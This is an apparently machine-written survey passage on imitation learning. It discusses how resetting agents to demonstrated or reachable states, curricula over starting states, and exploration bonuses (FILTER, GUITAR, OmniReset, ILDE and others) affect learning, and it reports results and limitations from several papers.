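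Resets can still do better than cloning because the agent experiences the consequences of its own later mistakes. In an example from Swamy and colleagues, the agent has to stay in the top two of three rows, and the expert always stays in the middle row. The agent's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row. A clone that copies the expert's first step is in the middle row at that point, so a slip takes it to the bottom. An agent that practises with its own second-step policy learns to move up first, so that a slip only takes it to the middle.

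The practical method, FILTER, mixes resets with ordinary starts. On simulated locomotion, resetting half the time worked better than resetting every time, perhaps because the agent also had to learn to accelerate from rest. In mazes, where exploration is harder, resetting every time worked better. FILTER learned significantly faster than the same method without resets on four of the five locomotion and maze tasks tested. The locomotion tasks used 25 demonstrations each, with random actions forced on the agent to make cloning harder.

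### Learners that cannot copy the expert

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where none of the learner's possible policies reproduces the expert's behaviour everywhere. The learner may be unable to reach an expert state, or to continue from it as the expert did. For example, a robot that cannot jump as high as a person gains little from practice that starts in mid-air beside a basketball hoop.

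No algorithm can solve every such problem efficiently. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert will report the value of any action on request. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add a condition on how flexible the learner is. Let ε_Π be the difference between how much an unrestricted agent could improve a policy at the expert's states and how much the learner can, in the worst case over policies and rewards. For a task of H steps and unlimited demonstrations, the average shortfall is then at most of the order of

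Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(ln |R| / n)

where ε is the error left by reinforcement learning, |R| is the number of candidate rewards and n is the number of reward updates. More practice shrinks the last two terms but not the first. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe the first term as linear in H, which is true only if ε_Π stays bounded as tasks get longer, since it can be as large as H. They also acknowledge that their condition ignores whether any policy could recover from a mistake.

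The theory recommends starting from states that the best policy *available to the learner* would visit. GUITAR takes these states from additional recordings, which may come from a worse policy than the expert's. The recordings help most if they include every state the best available policy visits, about as often as it visits them.

In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze in which a block closed the expert's route. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues compared three versions of the same imitation method, which started the robot from the usual place, from the expert's states, or from states on the open route. Only the version that started it on the open route solved the maze. In a milder test, a time limit kept the robot from reaching the second half of the expert's route. Starting from reachable states also sped up learning in this test, but by less.

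GUITAR had a lot of help in the blocked maze. Its starting states came from an agent that reinforcement learning had already trained to solve that maze. The discriminator also received only the robot's position along one axis, so that it would reward getting through the maze by any route. With the full position, it could have penalised the only route available.

Two simulated robots with altered limbs and joints could not be reset to expert states, because an expert's pose does not fit a body with different proportions. They learned faster when they started from states recorded with the altered body than when they started from the usual state.

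Even among states the learner can reach, some are much more useful starting points than others. In a large maze, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues split the recordings into those shorter than 500 steps and the rest. Starting from states in the short recordings worked as well as starting from states in all the recordings, while starting from states in the long ones failed. The states in the short recordings were more concentrated near the goals.

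### When nobody can restore a state

A simulator can start the learner in any demonstrated state by loading a few numbers, but with a real race car, a person would have to put the car back on the track already moving at racing speed. Swamy and colleagues name the need for such resets as a basic limitation of their approach.

One substitute is to run a cloned policy first and then hand control to the learner. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues made the switch at a random time and used expert recordings of only 50 to 600 steps, less than one full episode. This helped more when the clone was better, so it helps least on tasks where cloning does poorly and the learner most needs help. On a simulated humanoid, where the clone was poor, it brought no visible benefit.

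Another option is to put the expert's transitions in the replay buffer, as SQIL does. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) does this and also uses the expert's recorded next action when estimating the value of an expert state. Both changes significantly sped up learning on standard simulated robots, but neither puts the agent in the expert's states.

A designer can also train with resets in simulation and then transfer the policy to a real robot. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, did this for three assembly tasks. Using camera images as input, the real robot inserted a peg in 85% of attempts, screwed in a table leg in 56% and inserted a drawer in 15%.

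### Starts that resets do not cover

One obstacle to value spreading back is the missing chain of transitions, and resets remove it only near the states where practice begins. An agent that starts in the demonstrated region and moves at random gets about 30 steps down the corridor in a 1,000-step episode. As it improves, it turns back sooner and sees less of the corridor. If it is then deployed 500 steps away, as in the distant-start tests of MPAIL, it may have learned nothing about the states around it.

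The experiments by Yin and colleagues show a similar gap. Two of their comparison methods began episodes at points along 100 successful demonstrations. Agents trained with these methods learned to finish a task from near the goal but struggled to complete it from the beginning when the object could lie anywhere in a wide area. They did better when the object started in an area 300 times smaller.

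Yin and colleagues' own method, OmniReset, uses no demonstrations. It generates four kinds of starting states, with the gripper away from the object, close to it, holding it in the air, or holding it near the goal. Agents learned to succeed first from states near the goal and then from progressively earlier ones, although nobody had ordered the starting states. OmniReset uses a task reward that includes the distance to the goal, so the comparison does not show that resetting to a wider range of states would be enough with an imitation reward.

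When starts cover a wide range of states, the agent spends much of its practice on ones that are too easy or still impossible. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) estimates the agent's current success rate from each starting configuration and favours starts where that rate is intermediate. With its settings for assembly tasks, the sampler draws a start that the agent solves half the time about seven times as often as one it has never solved. With about a million simulations in parallel, this method reached 70% success at screwing a nut onto a bolt, compared with 6% for choosing starts uniformly. The same approach could extend an imitation agent's starts outwards from the demonstrations if the designer can generate the states in between and recognise success.

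Practice near the data sometimes transfers further than this suggests. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, trained language models on hard mathematics problems by supplying the beginning of a correct solution and letting the model complete it. This resets the model to a state partway through the solution, which in text only requires copying words. Training only on problems with a partial solution also substantially improved results on the same problems without one. Their full method trains on both versions, and with the same amount of computing it reached more than three times the accuracy of the strongest alternative on the original training problems.

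This transfer depends on the network generalising from the states it was trained in. A problem without a partial solution is still an ordinary input for a language model, but a car sideways in the grass may be unlike anything in the driving network's training.

### Paying for novelty

An exploration bonus needs no resets. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, add two bonuses to a discriminator's reward in a method called ILDE:

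- A *curiosity* bonus pays for transitions that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly.
- A *state* bonus pays log(1 + x), where x is the distance from the current state to one of its nearest neighbours in the agent's recent experience.

The curiosity bonus is the opposite of RED's reward, which is higher for familiar behaviour. Zhao and colleagues chose the bonus because they wanted the agent to surpass the expert, which requires leaving the recorded route.

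ILDE was tested on six Atari games, with only the first tenth of a recording that ended when the expert lost its first life. The table gives the average score as a multiple of the expert's. VAIL is a variant of GAIL, and GIRIL uses the curiosity bonus alone.

| Method | Score relative to the expert | Games above the expert |
|---|---|---|
| VAIL | 0.37 | 1 |
| ILDE without curiosity | 0.64 | 2 |
| ILDE without the state bonus | 3.50 | 4 |
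| ILDE without the imitation reward | 4.71 | 5 |
| GIRIL | 4.87 | 5 |
| ILDE | 5.33 | 6 |

Curiosity accounts for most of the gain. ILDE kept almost 90% of its score without the imitation reward. Adding the imitation reward to curiosity alone lowered the average from 4.87 to 3.50. The results also varied greatly between runs. On StarGunner, ILDE averaged 25,361 with a standard deviation of 38,557.

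Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on tasks that reward novelty, as many games do because a player who survives sees new scenes. The gains were smaller on simulated robots, where novelty and reward are less closely linked. ILDE scored 1,878 on Hopper, compared with 1,447 for GIRIL, and the two scored almost the same on Walker2D (998 and 997).

A theoretical version of ILDE provably converges, but the number of episodes in the bound grows with the eighth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by 256. The proof does not cover the version used in the experiments. It also does not guarantee that the agent will match the expert, because the objective it analyzes includes the curiosity bonus.

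Optimistic value estimates can encourage exploration without a separate bonus. *IL-SOAR* (2025) trains several Q-functions and combines them into a deliberately high estimate, which the agent acts on. This consistently improved CSIL and two other imitation methods on simulated robots.

More varied behaviour is not always enough to find a rare success. *POPE* (2026) tested two ways of encouraging a language model to vary the individual tokens (word fragments) it wrote while solving hard mathematics problems. With one, the model failed all eight attempts on about as many problems as it did with ordinary training. The other made exploration effectively random.

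Neither of ILDE's bonuses shows an agent far from the demonstrations how to get back. Like a discriminator's changing reward, the state bonus reliably leads the agent back only if the corridor is closed behind it. The curiosity bonus may even keep the agent away, because it is largest where the demonstrations are least informative. In the tree with a million leaves, a novelty bonus makes every untried leaf equally attractive, so the agent would try about half a million of them, on average, before it found the reward.
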